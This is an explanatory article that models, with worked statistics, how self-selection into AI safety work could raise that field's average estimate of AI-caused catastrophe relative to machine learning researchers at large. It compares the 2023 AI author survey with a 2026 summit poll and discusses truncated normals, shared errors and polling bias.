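# Statistical models of how self-selection skews an expert community's average belief about AI risk

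## The question and the two surveys that raise it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. On average, people in that field give much higher odds of such a catastrophe than machine learning researchers at large. One obvious question is which group knows better. Both are well informed. Safety researchers have usually spent longer on the question of catastrophe, and machine learning researchers include most of the people who build the technology.

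But the two groups also formed differently. Hardly anyone takes up machine learning because of a view about extinction, whereas many people join AI safety because they already think the danger is large, and people who think it is small mostly do something else. So a survey of AI safety researchers measures an opinion that helped determine who joined the field.

Self-selection can raise a group's average estimate even if no one reasons badly. Suppose five equally careful people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 25%, and only those above 10% think the problem worth a career. The field's two members then average 18.5%, compared with 9% for all five people, even though no one has changed their mind. To judge how large this effect can get among real researchers, and how much of the real gap it could explain, we first need to know what the gap is.

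### Machine learning authors, 2023

The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR), emailed about 20,000 of them in October 2023, and got answers from 2,778, a response rate of 15%. To keep people's views about risk from affecting whether they responded, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50.

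Each respondent got one of three extinction questions at random. The general one asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species, with no deadline. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the mean for comparison with its own poll. The mean is more than three times the median, which indicates a long upper tail, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.

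A version that added "within the next 100 years" also had a median of 5%. A third version, which asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%. These catastrophes cannot be more probable than those covered by the general question, which includes them. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite such framing effects as a reason to doubt that even the aggregate figures are accurate forecasts.

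This group is not entirely free of selection on concern about AI, since safety researchers publish at the same venues. As a check, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The worked examples take their baseline figures from the 2023 round, which had the larger sample. Opinion may well have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, that question was about policy, and a person could favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

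### Summit attendees, 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leading figures in existential risk work, polled attendees before the event. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the machine learning authors' median.

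The two surveys asked different questions. The Summit question did not mention AI, so respondents could also count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which raises their estimates. It also covered only the period up to 2100, which lowers them. Both questions leave "disempowerment" open to interpretation, and one attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even be a bad outcome. The surveys were also separated by more than two years of AI progress. The net effect of these differences is hard to tell, so the size of the gap is best treated as approximate.

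The organisers published the results with a warning that the respondents were a self-selected group of practitioners, and that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. One commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, had pointed them to memos by central members of that cluster, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser conceded that the event selects for such views but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed several schools of thought that a fair sample would need, including academic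 machine learning and the campaign for a pause, and an attendee replied that about half of them had decent representation.

According to a further comment, people who worry about the harms AI does now, and do not expect human-level systems soon, tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, for example, relays critics' complaint that speculative scenarios draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. These ethicists may know a great deal about AI, but their low estimates of extinction risk never enter the safety field's average.

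Looser forms of selection can produce still higher estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the higher figure, along with changes to the question and the passage of time.

### Philosophers of religion, and what selection is not

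Philosophy has an older case of the same pattern. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, roughly 15% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with above 70% of specialists in philosophy of religion.

A theist can say that the people who know the arguments for God best mostly find them convincing, and an atheist can answer that believers are the ones who go into the subject. A single poll cannot settle this, because both explanations fit the same percentages. It would help to know how many of the specialists believed before they specialised. People tend to pick whichever explanation suits them, and anyone who dismisses philosophers of religion as self-selected should hesitate to cite the AI safety field's average belief about risk as expert testimony, unless they can say how the cases differ.

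The 2023 survey contains the same ambiguity. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue had a median extinction estimate of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues do not treat this as proof that reflection raises the estimate. They write that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but people may also think about it because they are concerned.

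Selection in the strict sense changes a community's average estimate by changing who belongs to it, while each person's estimate stays the same. Someone who says 20% before joining the field still says 20% a year later. Two other processes change people's estimates. One is motivated reasoning. Someone who has spent five years on AI risk would rather not have wasted them, and may give too much weight to evidence that the risk is high. The other is social pressure. A newcomer at 3% who hears colleagues mention 30% may raise their estimate, or may just stop saying 3% aloud. The complaint about the Summit memos involved both selection and influence on estimates, since it concerned whom the organisers invited and what the guests then read.

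The simplest selection models leave out motivated reasoning and social pressure. Both surely occur, including among machine learning researchers, whose salaries give them a reason to play down the risk. Leaving them out shows how large a gap selection can produce when everyone is honest and careful. Only the rest of the gap needs another explanation. Bias is one candidate, and unfamiliarity with AI safety is another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core safety concepts.

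### Measuring the gap in log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for this subject because a four-point rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the risk by five, while the same rise from 46% to 50% barely changes it. Log-odds reflect this difference in proportion. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
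|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |

The log-odds scale has no floor or ceiling, so it can't represent an answer of exactly 0% or 100%. It suits reasoning about evidence because, by Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to everybody's log-odds. For example, an observation three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe adds ln 3, or about 1.10, whether the person started at 1% or at 50%.

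The distance between the two survey medians, in a calculation made for this reference, is

ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.05/0.95) = −1.10 − (−2.94) ≈ 1.85,

which amounts to multiplying the odds by 19/3, or about 6.3. Call everyone who could plausibly have entered AI safety the population, and those who did enter the field. The selection shift is then the field's mean estimate minus the population's mean estimate, in log-odds. If machine learning authors can stand in for the population and Summit attendees for the field, selection would have to produce a shift of about 1.85 to account for the whole gap. Neither stand-in is perfect. Philosophers, economists and civil servants also enter AI safety, and Summit attendees are its leaders rather than a cross-section.

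The models also usually assume that opinions follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Its mean sets the centre, and its standard deviation measures how widely the values scatter. About 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The worked examples use an illustrative population whose log-odds are normally distributed with a mean of −2.94 (an estimate of 5%) and a standard deviation of 1.5.

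- One standard deviation either side of the centre is −4.44 to −1.44. Converting back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds, gives 1.2% to 19%.
- Two standard deviations either side is −5.94 to 0.06, or 0.3% to 51%.
- The Summit median of 25% lies (−1.10 + 2.94)/1.5 ≈ 1.23 standard deviations above the centre, and about 11% of the population is at or above it.

So one person in nine in this population already holds the view of the median Summit attendee, before any mechanism has acted on anybody.

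The bell curve is a simplification and is probably too narrow. Numerical integration gives the illustrative population a mean probability of about 10%, well below the survey's 16.2%. Matching the survey would take a standard deviation of about 2.4. Real answers also don't spread smoothly, because people favor round numbers. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or below and 47% answered 10% or above, so at most 3% gave an answer in between. A standard deviation of 1.5 is the cautious choice, since selection generally skews the average more when opinions are more spread out.

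### What a correct estimate would be

To say that self-selection skews the average estimate, one needs a correct value to compare it with. That value is hard to define because AI will either cause such a catastrophe or it won't, and neither outcome is "5%". Weather forecasts can be checked by collecting all the days on which a forecaster gave a 5% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about one in twenty. Extinction offers no such series, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened. Even a century without extinction would be only weak evidence for one estimate over another. Someone who had said 5% gave that outcome a probability of 0.95 and someone who had said 25% gave it 0.75, so survival favours the lower estimate by only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27 to 1.

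A probability can be right or wrong relative to evidence. If a coin has landed under a cup, the result is fixed, but 50% is still the correct probability of heads for anyone who cannot look. Similarly, the target value for AI risk is the probability a competent assessor would give after pooling all the evidence that the population holds. It changes as evidence comes in, and no survey measures it. It may not be a single number, since two competent assessors with different starting assumptions might pool the same evidence and still disagree. The models treat it as one number because otherwise errors would have no definite size.

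Person i's estimate, in log-odds, is then

estimate(i) = target value + shared error + individual error(i).

The individual error is the part unrelated to other people's errors. It might come from a paper this person happened to read, an arithmetic mistake or a gloomy week. The shared error is the part that everyone in the population has in common. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how large the shared error could be. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events such as death by lightning. Whichever format is misleading, it affects everyone who sees it, so their answers can agree closely and still all be far from the truth.

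## Entry above a threshold

The basic model of entry sets the shared error to zero. Each person's estimate, in log-odds, is then the target value plus an individual error drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the population's mean estimate equals the target value. A person joins the field if and only if their estimate lies above an entry threshold.

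In reality people also weigh pay, talent and where they want to live, so belief and entry are only loosely related. The strict rule is still worth studying because, for a field of a given size, no other way of picking members from the same population would produce a higher mean estimate.

### The mean of the field

The field's mean estimate is

field mean = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the population's estimates, in log-odds. The entry threshold t, also in log-odds, is a = (t − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean. φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at a, and Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the left of a. So 1 − Φ(a) is the share of the population that exceeds the threshold and so enters. The fraction φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) is the inverse Mills ratio, the mean of a standard normal variable among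 values above a.

The fraction comes from weighting each value of z above a by the height of the bell curve, φ(z), adding up the results and dividing by the share of cases above a. The curve's slope at z is −zφ(z), so the sum of zφ(z) from a upwards equals the curve's net drop from φ(a) to zero, which is φ(a). Multiplying the fraction by σ and adding μ converts it from standard units back to log-odds.

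The formula is standard in several subjects. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) uses it to calculate the average loss in the worst cases a financial firm might face. Plant and animal breeders use it to predict how far the individuals they keep will exceed the average of the whole stock. They call the ratio the selection intensity. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) gives it as the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion kept.

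Suppose 10% of the illustrative population enters. The top 10% of a standard normal distribution lies above the cut-off a = 1.282, where the height of the curve is 0.1755. The inverse Mills ratio is 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755, and the selection shift is 1.5 × 1.755 = 2.63. The field's mean is then −2.94 + 2.63 = −0.31, or 42%. The other rows were calculated for this reference using the same steps.

| Share entering | a | Entry threshold as an estimate | Inverse Mills ratio | Selection shift | Field mean (log-odds) | Converted back |
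|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 0.798 | 1.20 | −1.75 | 15% |
| 10% | 1.282 | 26% | 1.755 | 2.63 | −0.31 | 42% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 38% | 2.063 | 3.09 | +0.15 | 54% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 63% | 2.665 | 4.00 | +1.05 | 74% |

These are large effects. The population's mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5%, which is assumed to be correct. If the field consists of the most worried twentieth of the population, its members' mean estimate is slightly above 50%.

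The last column converts the mean of the members' log-odds to a percentage, which differs somewhat from the mean of their percentages. When half the population enters, for instance, the mean percentage is about 18% rather than 15%. Surveys often report medians instead, which are easy to calculate from the model. If 10% of the population enters, half of the members lie above the field's median, so only 5% of the population exceeds it, which puts the median at 38% in the table.

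All of this can happen even if the members are not unusually biased. Economists have had a similar argument about entrepreneurs, who tend to rate their own chances highly and often fail. Hogarth and Karelaia (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, argue that imperfect judgment is enough to produce this pattern, which many researchers had taken as proof of overconfidence. In a working-paper version, they simulated people who judged their own skill with some error and started a business if the judgment was favourable enough. Self-assessments were right on average across the population, but entrants tended to overrate themselves and people who stayed out tended to underrate themselves. In the most demanding market, entrants who failed overrated their skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average, even when self-assessed and actual skill had a correlation of 0.9.

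The comparison with entrepreneurs is limited because their skill varies, so some of the confident ones are confident because they are good. The target value for AI risk, by contrast, is the same for everyone, so the basic model treats all differences of opinion, and the entire selection shift, as error. It also assumes that everyone judges the risk equally well. If some people were quicker to recognise a real danger, they would tend to enter the field early, and the field's mean might then be closer to the target value than the population's.

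### Disagreement and exclusivity

For a given share entering, the selection shift is proportional to σ, the spread of opinion in the population. If everyone agreed, there would be no worried minority to recruit and the shift would be zero. With 10% entering and the population's mean still at 5%, the results (calculated for this reference) are:

- With a standard deviation of 1.0, the shift is 1.0 × 1.755 = 1.76 and the field's average is 23%.
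- With 1.5, the shift is 2.63 and the average is 42%.
- With 2.4, roughly the value needed to reproduce the mean answer in the 2023 survey of machine learning authors, the shift is 4.21 and the average is 78%.

The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. A survey that reports only a median gives no information about it.

The shift is proportional to the standard deviation if the share entering stays fixed, as it might if funders pay for a set number of jobs, but not if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose people enter whenever their estimate exceeds 26%, and the standard deviation halves from 1.5 to 0.75. The threshold is then 2.56 standard deviations above the population mean rather than 1.28, and only about 0.5% of the population passes it. The shift falls from 2.63 to 2.16 rather than halving. It can't fall much further, because the field's mean can't be below the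 threshold.

The shift grows slowly as the field becomes more selective. A field that takes 1% of the population is fifty times as selective as one that takes half, but its shift is only 3.3 times as large. Going from 10% to 1% adds 1.37 log-odds to the shift, and going from 1% to 0.1% adds another 1.05, which brings the field's average to 89%. The normal curve falls off so quickly that most people who pass a high threshold only just pass it. The average member is 1.20 log-odds above the threshold when the field takes half the population, but only 0.51 above it when the field takes 1%.

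A rough estimate of how many people could plausibly have gone into AI safety is often good enough. Two reasonable counts could easily differ by a factor of two, but changing the share who enter from 5% to 10% changes the estimated skew by only 0.46 log-odds. Mistaking a standard deviation of 1.5 for 1.0 would cause a larger error.

### Why the members agree with one another

If members of a selective field bunch just above the threshold, they must also be close to one another. The formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) makes this exact. Write λ for the inverse Mills ratio. The same kind of sum as before, with z² in place of z, gives the average squared value above the cut-off as 1 + aλ. Subtracting the square of the mean, λ², leaves

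variance inside the field = σ² × (1 + aλ − λ²) = σ² × (1 − λ(λ − a)).

When 10% enter, λ(λ − a) = 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282) = 0.83, so selection removes 83% of the variance and the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × √0.17 ≈ 0.62. It is 0.90 when half enter, 0.56 when 5% enter and 0.47 when 1% enter.

Breeders know this narrowing well because it leaves them less variation to work with. *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) gives the usual reduction in variance among selected parents as 70% to 90%, and as 86% when the breeder keeps the top 5%. The formula above also gives 86%.

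In the full illustrative population, the middle half of estimates runs from about 2% to 13%, so the upper end is more than six times the lower. In a field made up of the top 1%, the middle half runs from 67% to 78%. In the model, members of this field agree because people who disagreed with them never joined, not because they discussed their estimates with each other. An outsider could easily conclude that they had examined the evidence and converged.

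The narrowing can also be used to test the model, and beliefs in real fields seem to vary more than it predicts. About 11% of the illustrative population is at or above the Summit attendees' median of 25%. For 25% to be the field's median, the field would have to include twice as many people, or 22% of the population, which puts the entry threshold at about 14%. The middle half of the field would then run from 19% to 37%. The middle half of the attendees' actual answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest answer was 5%, which is below the threshold. Attendees were answering a broader question, which may account for some of the scatter. A field of 1% of the population fits far worse, because every member would have to be at 63% or above.

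So belief alone does not sort people into the field as sharply as the model assumes. The table's figures for small fields are much higher than anything the Summit poll found, as expected of an upper limit. The model's failure here is not evidence against selection itself, because a looser connection between belief and entry would both reduce the shift and let in more people with low estimates.

If beliefs are normally distributed and people enter a field only above a fixed threshold, news that slightly shifts the population's average belief shifts the field's average by only a fraction as much. That fraction is the variance of beliefs within the field divided by the variance in the population, which is 0.17 for a field containing 10% of the population. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) includes a proof for cases below a cut-off, and the same result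 holds above one by symmetry.

Suppose new evidence triples the odds that everyone assigns to catastrophe, which adds 1.10 to their log-odds. The population's average rises from 5% to 14%. If the entry threshold stays at 26% and everyone now above it joins, the field grows from 10% of the population to 29%. Its original members, who averaged 42%, now average 69%, but the newcomers' lower estimates bring the average of the enlarged field down to 48%. Someone tracking only the field's average would see a rise of six points and might conclude that the evidence had changed the experts' beliefs only slightly.

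### Whether selection cuts both ways

If worried people leave the general population for AI safety, the people who remain should be less worried than the population was. One commenter applied this reasoning to forecasters in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about why superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) give lower estimates than AI specialists. The commenter accepted that perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% bother to become safety researchers, but replied that forecasting experts above 1% might already have done so, which would make the remaining forecasters a selected group too.

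The reply is right about the direction. To find the size of the effect, note that insiders and outsiders together make up the population, so their shifts must balance:

share inside × shift inside + share outside × shift outside = 0.

This holds for any distribution of opinion. If 1% of people are inside the community and the shift inside is 4.00, then 0.01 × 4.00 + 0.99 × shift outside = 0, so the shift outside is −0.04. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives the other cases.

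| Share inside | Shift inside | Shift outside | Outsiders' average, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.20 | −1.20 | 1.6% |
| 10% | +2.63 | −0.29 | 3.8% |
| 5% | +3.09 | −0.16 | 4.3% |
| 1% | +4.00 | −0.04 | 4.8% |

When half the population enters the field, selection distorts both groups' averages equally, so neither group is more representative of the whole. When only 1% enters, the insiders' average shifts 99 times as far as the outsiders' in log-odds. If the population's average is 5%, the insiders' is 74% and the outsiders' is 4.8%, so the outsiders' average is a close approximation of the population's.

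The forum example makes the reply look stronger than it is because it uses such a low threshold. About 86% of the illustrative population gives an estimate above 1%. If all of them had gone into AI safety, the field's average would be only 7%, while the few people left outside would average about 0.5%, and theirs would be the badly skewed average. But AI safety has obviously not attracted 86% of the people who could have joined it, and most people with an estimate above 1% do other work.

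The reply would be stronger if it considered only forecasters. The balance condition applies to any group that loses members to the field, and the effect depends on the share of the group that left. If the most worried tenth of would-be professional forecasters had gone into AI safety instead, the average belief of those who remained would be 0.29 log-odds too low. This is possible, since forecasting and AI safety recruit from overlapping circles, but it would explain only a small part of a gap as large as the 1.85 log-odds between the two surveys.

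The correction is probably even smaller for the 2023 survey of machine learning authors. Safety researchers were eligible to answer it, so the survey population already included some of the people assumed to be missing in the reply.

### Fatter tails and lopsided populations

Nobody knows whether opinions about AI risk follow a normal distribution in log-odds, and a wrong assumption about shape does the most harm at extremes such as the top 1% of a population. Norton and colleagues give formulas for the mean above a cut-off in many other distributions. Two of these, the logistic and the Laplace, are symmetrical like the normal distribution but have fatter tails, so they put more people at the extremes. The logistic distribution has slightly fatter tails, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle, has much fatter ones.

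For a Laplace distribution, if a share p of the population enters, and p is no more than half, the shift is b × (1 − ln(2p)), where b is the standard deviation divided by √2. In the illustrative population, b = 1.5/1.414 = 1.06. With 1% entering, the shift is 1.06 × (1 + 3.91) = 5.21, so the field's mean is −2.94 + 5.21 = 2.27, or 91%.

The same calculation for each share, with the population's mean and standard deviation unchanged, gives these averages for the field, converted back from mean log-odds:

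| Share entering | Normal | Logistic | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| 10% | 42% | 44% | 46% |
| 5% | 54% | 58% | 64% |
| 1% | 74% | 84% | 91% |

The choice of distribution hardly matters for a field that takes a tenth of the population or more, but it matters a great deal for a very small one. In the Laplace case, the shift doesn't slow down as the field gets more exclusive, because each tenfold cut in the share entering adds the same 2.44 log-odds. Members also don't bunch more closely at higher thresholds, because the average member is always 1.06 above the threshold. A small field drawn from such a population would be both more extreme and more divided than the normal model suggests.

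Lopsided populations can differ far more, even when they all average 5% and have the same standard deviation as before. The exponential distribution is an extreme case, in which nobody is far below the average but a long tail of people is far above it. The shift is then −1.5 × ln(p), so a field of 1% has a shift of 6.91 and an average of 98%. If the distribution is reversed, the long tail consists of people who think the risk is negligible, and the highest estimate anyone holds is 1.5 log-odds above the mean, or 19%. A field of 1% then averages about 19%, because its members' estimates are all close to that maximum.

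The 2023 survey had the same median as the illustrative population but a higher mean, which suggests more high estimates. A wider spread or a longer upper tail would explain this, and the mean and median alone are not enough to determine which it is. Either would make the shift for a small field larger than the normal table shows.

Real answers also cluster at a few values. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses a simple case to show the problem this causes for breeders. If 10% of pigs have damaged tails and the other 90% have undamaged ones, a breeder who selects only on visible damage gains nothing by becoming stricter, because the best 5% and the best 50% are equally undamaged. The standard tables of selection intensity therefore overstate what selection can achieve.

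Estimates of AI risk cluster at round numbers. Raising the entry threshold from 6% to 9% would exclude about 11% of the population in the normal model, but at most 3% of the machine learning authors. Raising it from 9% to 11% would exclude everyone who had answered exactly 10%.

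## Shared errors and individual errors

The basic model of entry set the shared error to zero, so the population was right on average. Suppose it isn't. Perhaps everyone has read the same overconfident paper, or nobody has thought of a particular danger. A shared error moves every estimate by the same amount in log-odds and leaves people in the same order, so the same individuals make up the most worried twentieth of the population. Selection acts only on the differences between people, which gives

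field mean = target value + shared error + selection shift.

The population's mean is the same sum without the last term. Comparing the two groups can therefore reveal the selection shift but not the shared error, which determines which group is closer to the truth. When 5% of the illustrative population enters the field, the population averages 5% and the field 54%. If the target value is 5%, the field is wrong by the whole shift of 3.09. If the target value is 25%, the whole population shares an underestimate of 1.85, but the field overshoots by only 1.25, so the field is closer. The two groups are equally far from the target when it is halfway between their means, calculated for this reference as about 20%: (−2.94 + 0.15)/2 ≈ −1.40.

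So a safety researcher can accept that selection has multiplied the field's average odds by 22 and still think the field is closer to the truth than everyone else. But they need a reason other than the field's own average to believe that the population's estimates are much too low.

### More members, same bias

Suppose a field of 100 people comes from the top 5% of a population of 2,000. Members' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.56, so the sampling error of their average (how much it would typically vary if chance had produced a different 100 members) is 0.56/√100 ≈ 0.06. The shift caused by selection is about 55 times as large. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 51% to 56%, while the population's average is 5%.

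If the field grows to 10,000 members, from a population of 200,000, the sampling error falls to 0.006 and the interval narrows to between 53.5% and 54%. The shift is still 3.09, because the share entering hasn't changed. Measured in sampling errors, the average is now ten times as far from the population's mean as before. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern for election polls. If willingness to respond is correlated with voting preference, and the sampled share of the population stays fixed, the poll's error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

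An identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why numbers don't help. For any sample from any population,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. For the top 5% of the illustrative population, this gives 0.473 × 4.36 × 1.5 ≈ 3.09. The identity requires no bell curve, and the number of people enters it only through the share.

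A correlation of 0.473 is very large for survey research. For a large survey on the 2016 US election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded. Even that made 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that an online survey of vaccine uptake in India, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was only as accurate as a random sample of two. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a Facebook-based survey overestimated state-level uptake by 16 percentage points in March 2021, with confidence intervals far too narrow to include the true figure.

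The selected field's average is even less accurate. If the shared error is zero, the error in that average is about twice the typical error of one person picked at random from the population, which is 1.5 log-odds.

### When people rely on the same evidence

Because the selection shift is proportional to the spread of opinion, it shrinks when people rely on the same evidence and so differ less. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, give a model that makes this exact. Everyone sees some common evidence, and each person also has some evidence of their own. Their best estimate is a weighted average,

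estimate = (1 − w) × common evidence + w × own evidence,

with w = ℓ/(m + ℓ), where m is the amount of common evidence and ℓ the amount each person holds privately.

This model also explains how careful people can end up with a shared error. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, shows that as an unselected crowd grows, its average settles at (1 − w) × common evidence + w × target value, where w is the weight each person gives their private evidence. The private errors cancel, but each additional person counts the common evidence again. Suppose 100 people each have one private item and all share one common item of equal quality. Someone who pooled all 101 items would give the common item 1/101 of the weight, whereas the average of the 100 estimates gives it half.

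In this application of the model, each item of evidence is a reading of the target value, in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 3. Everyone has one private item and the same m common items, where m varies. The individual error has a standard deviation of 3/(m + 1), and the typical size of the shared error is 3√m/(m + 1). These figures were calculated for this reference, with 5% of the population entering.

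| Common items | Weight on own item | Standard deviation of individual error | Typical shared error | Selection shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 6.19 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The row with one common item has the same spread of opinion as the illustrative population. With nine common items, a population averaging 5% produces a field averaging only 9%. The error that the population and the field share is then typically larger than the difference between them.

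Forecasting researchers usually regard shared information as the problem, because averaging can't remove the errors it causes. In a selective field, however, individual errors can distort the average more. When 5% of people enter the field, each log-odds unit of spread in individual errors raises the field's mean by 2.06 log-odds, while each unit of shared error moves it by 1, up or down.

AI researchers read many of the same papers, but their answers to the 2023 survey still differed widely. Either they have a good deal of private evidence or they interpret the shared evidence very differently, and self-selection acts on both private evidence and interpretation.

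### What the size of the field reveals

With a fixed entry threshold, as the earlier example of tripled odds showed, the newcomers whom alarming news brings in hold down the field's average. The field's size responds much more strongly. Suppose people enter when their estimate exceeds 38% (−0.48 in log-odds), which admits 5% of the illustrative population, and then something adds 1 to everybody's log-odds. The steps, worked out for this reference, are:

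- The population's mean rises from −2.94 to −1.94, or from 5% to 12.5%.
- The threshold is now (−0.48 + 1.94)/1.5 ≈ 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, down from 1.645, so about 16% of the population passes it.
- The inverse Mills ratio falls from 2.06 to 1.51, and the selection shift from 3.09 to 2.26.
- The field's mean goes from −2.94 + 3.09 = 0.15 to −1.94 + 2.26 = 0.32, or from 54% to 58%.

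The field has more than tripled in size, but its average belief has risen by only 0.17. In a population of 2,000, membership would grow from 100 to about 328. That increase is about 23 times the typical chance variation of about 10 people, while the rise in average belief is only about three times its sampling error. An outsider could therefore detect a change in the evidence more easily from the number of members than from their average belief.

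The reasoning also runs backwards. If a share q of the population enters, the threshold must lie z standard deviations above the mean, where z is the point that a share q of a standard normal distribution exceeds. Rearranging gives

population mean = threshold − σ × z.

With 16.4% entering, z is 0.978, and the estimate is −0.48 − 1.5 × 0.978 ≈ −1.94, which recovers the 12.5%.

This method of undoing selection doesn't require a survey, but it does require a known threshold, and any error in the threshold biases the estimate. When 5% of people join at a true threshold of 38%, an analyst who believes the threshold is 20% will estimate the population's mean at 2% instead of 5%, and one who believes it is 60% will estimate 11%. An error in the standard deviation also biases the estimate. Using 2.4 instead of 1.5 gives about 1%.

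Thresholds also move for reasons unrelated to evidence. New funding can make safety work attractive to people who were never worried enough to take a pay cut. If the threshold fell from 38% to about 19% and nobody changed their mind, the field would grow from 5% to 16% of the population, as in the example above, but its average would drop to 34%. An observer who knows the field's size and average can tell these cases apart without knowing the threshold. Subtracting the selection shift from the field's mean gives the population's mean, which is 0.32 − 2.26 = −1.94 if the evidence changed and −0.68 − 2.26 = −2.94 if funding lowered the threshold. This calculation still relies on the standard deviation, the bell curve and a strict rule of entry.

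None of this removes the shared error. Imagine one world in which the target value is 2% and everybody overestimates it by 0.95 in log-odds, and another in which it is 12% and everybody underestimates it by 0.95. The population's mean is 5% in both, so the same people join and give the same answers. A frightening but misleading film that added 1 to everyone's log-odds would enlarge the field as much as sound evidence that did the same, so growth in the field indicates that people have become more worried, but not whether their worry is justified.

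### Pooling among members

Members of a field talk to one another, and it's usually sensible to move towards the views of well-informed colleagues. In the field made up of the top 5%, the middle half of estimates runs from 43% to 60%. If each member moves halfway to the average, in log-odds, that range narrows to between 48% and 57%. If they move all the way, every estimate becomes 54%. The average doesn't change, so the members agree more closely on a value that is as far above the population's average as before. They may also feel surer of it, since a hundred careful people have discussed their estimates.

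To correct for selection, a member would have to account for the 1,900 people who aren't in the room, all of whom put the risk below 38%. People are bad at making this kind of correction. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, had 192 participants decide whether to invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22. Each participant saw one die and the results of earlier projects that other people had funded after seeing a different die. Participants had passed a quiz on the rules, and could have worked out from them that investing was profitable only on a 9 or 10. Someone who took the funded projects as typical would invest on a 6 or higher. Participants relied heavily on the record of funded projects and invested too readily.

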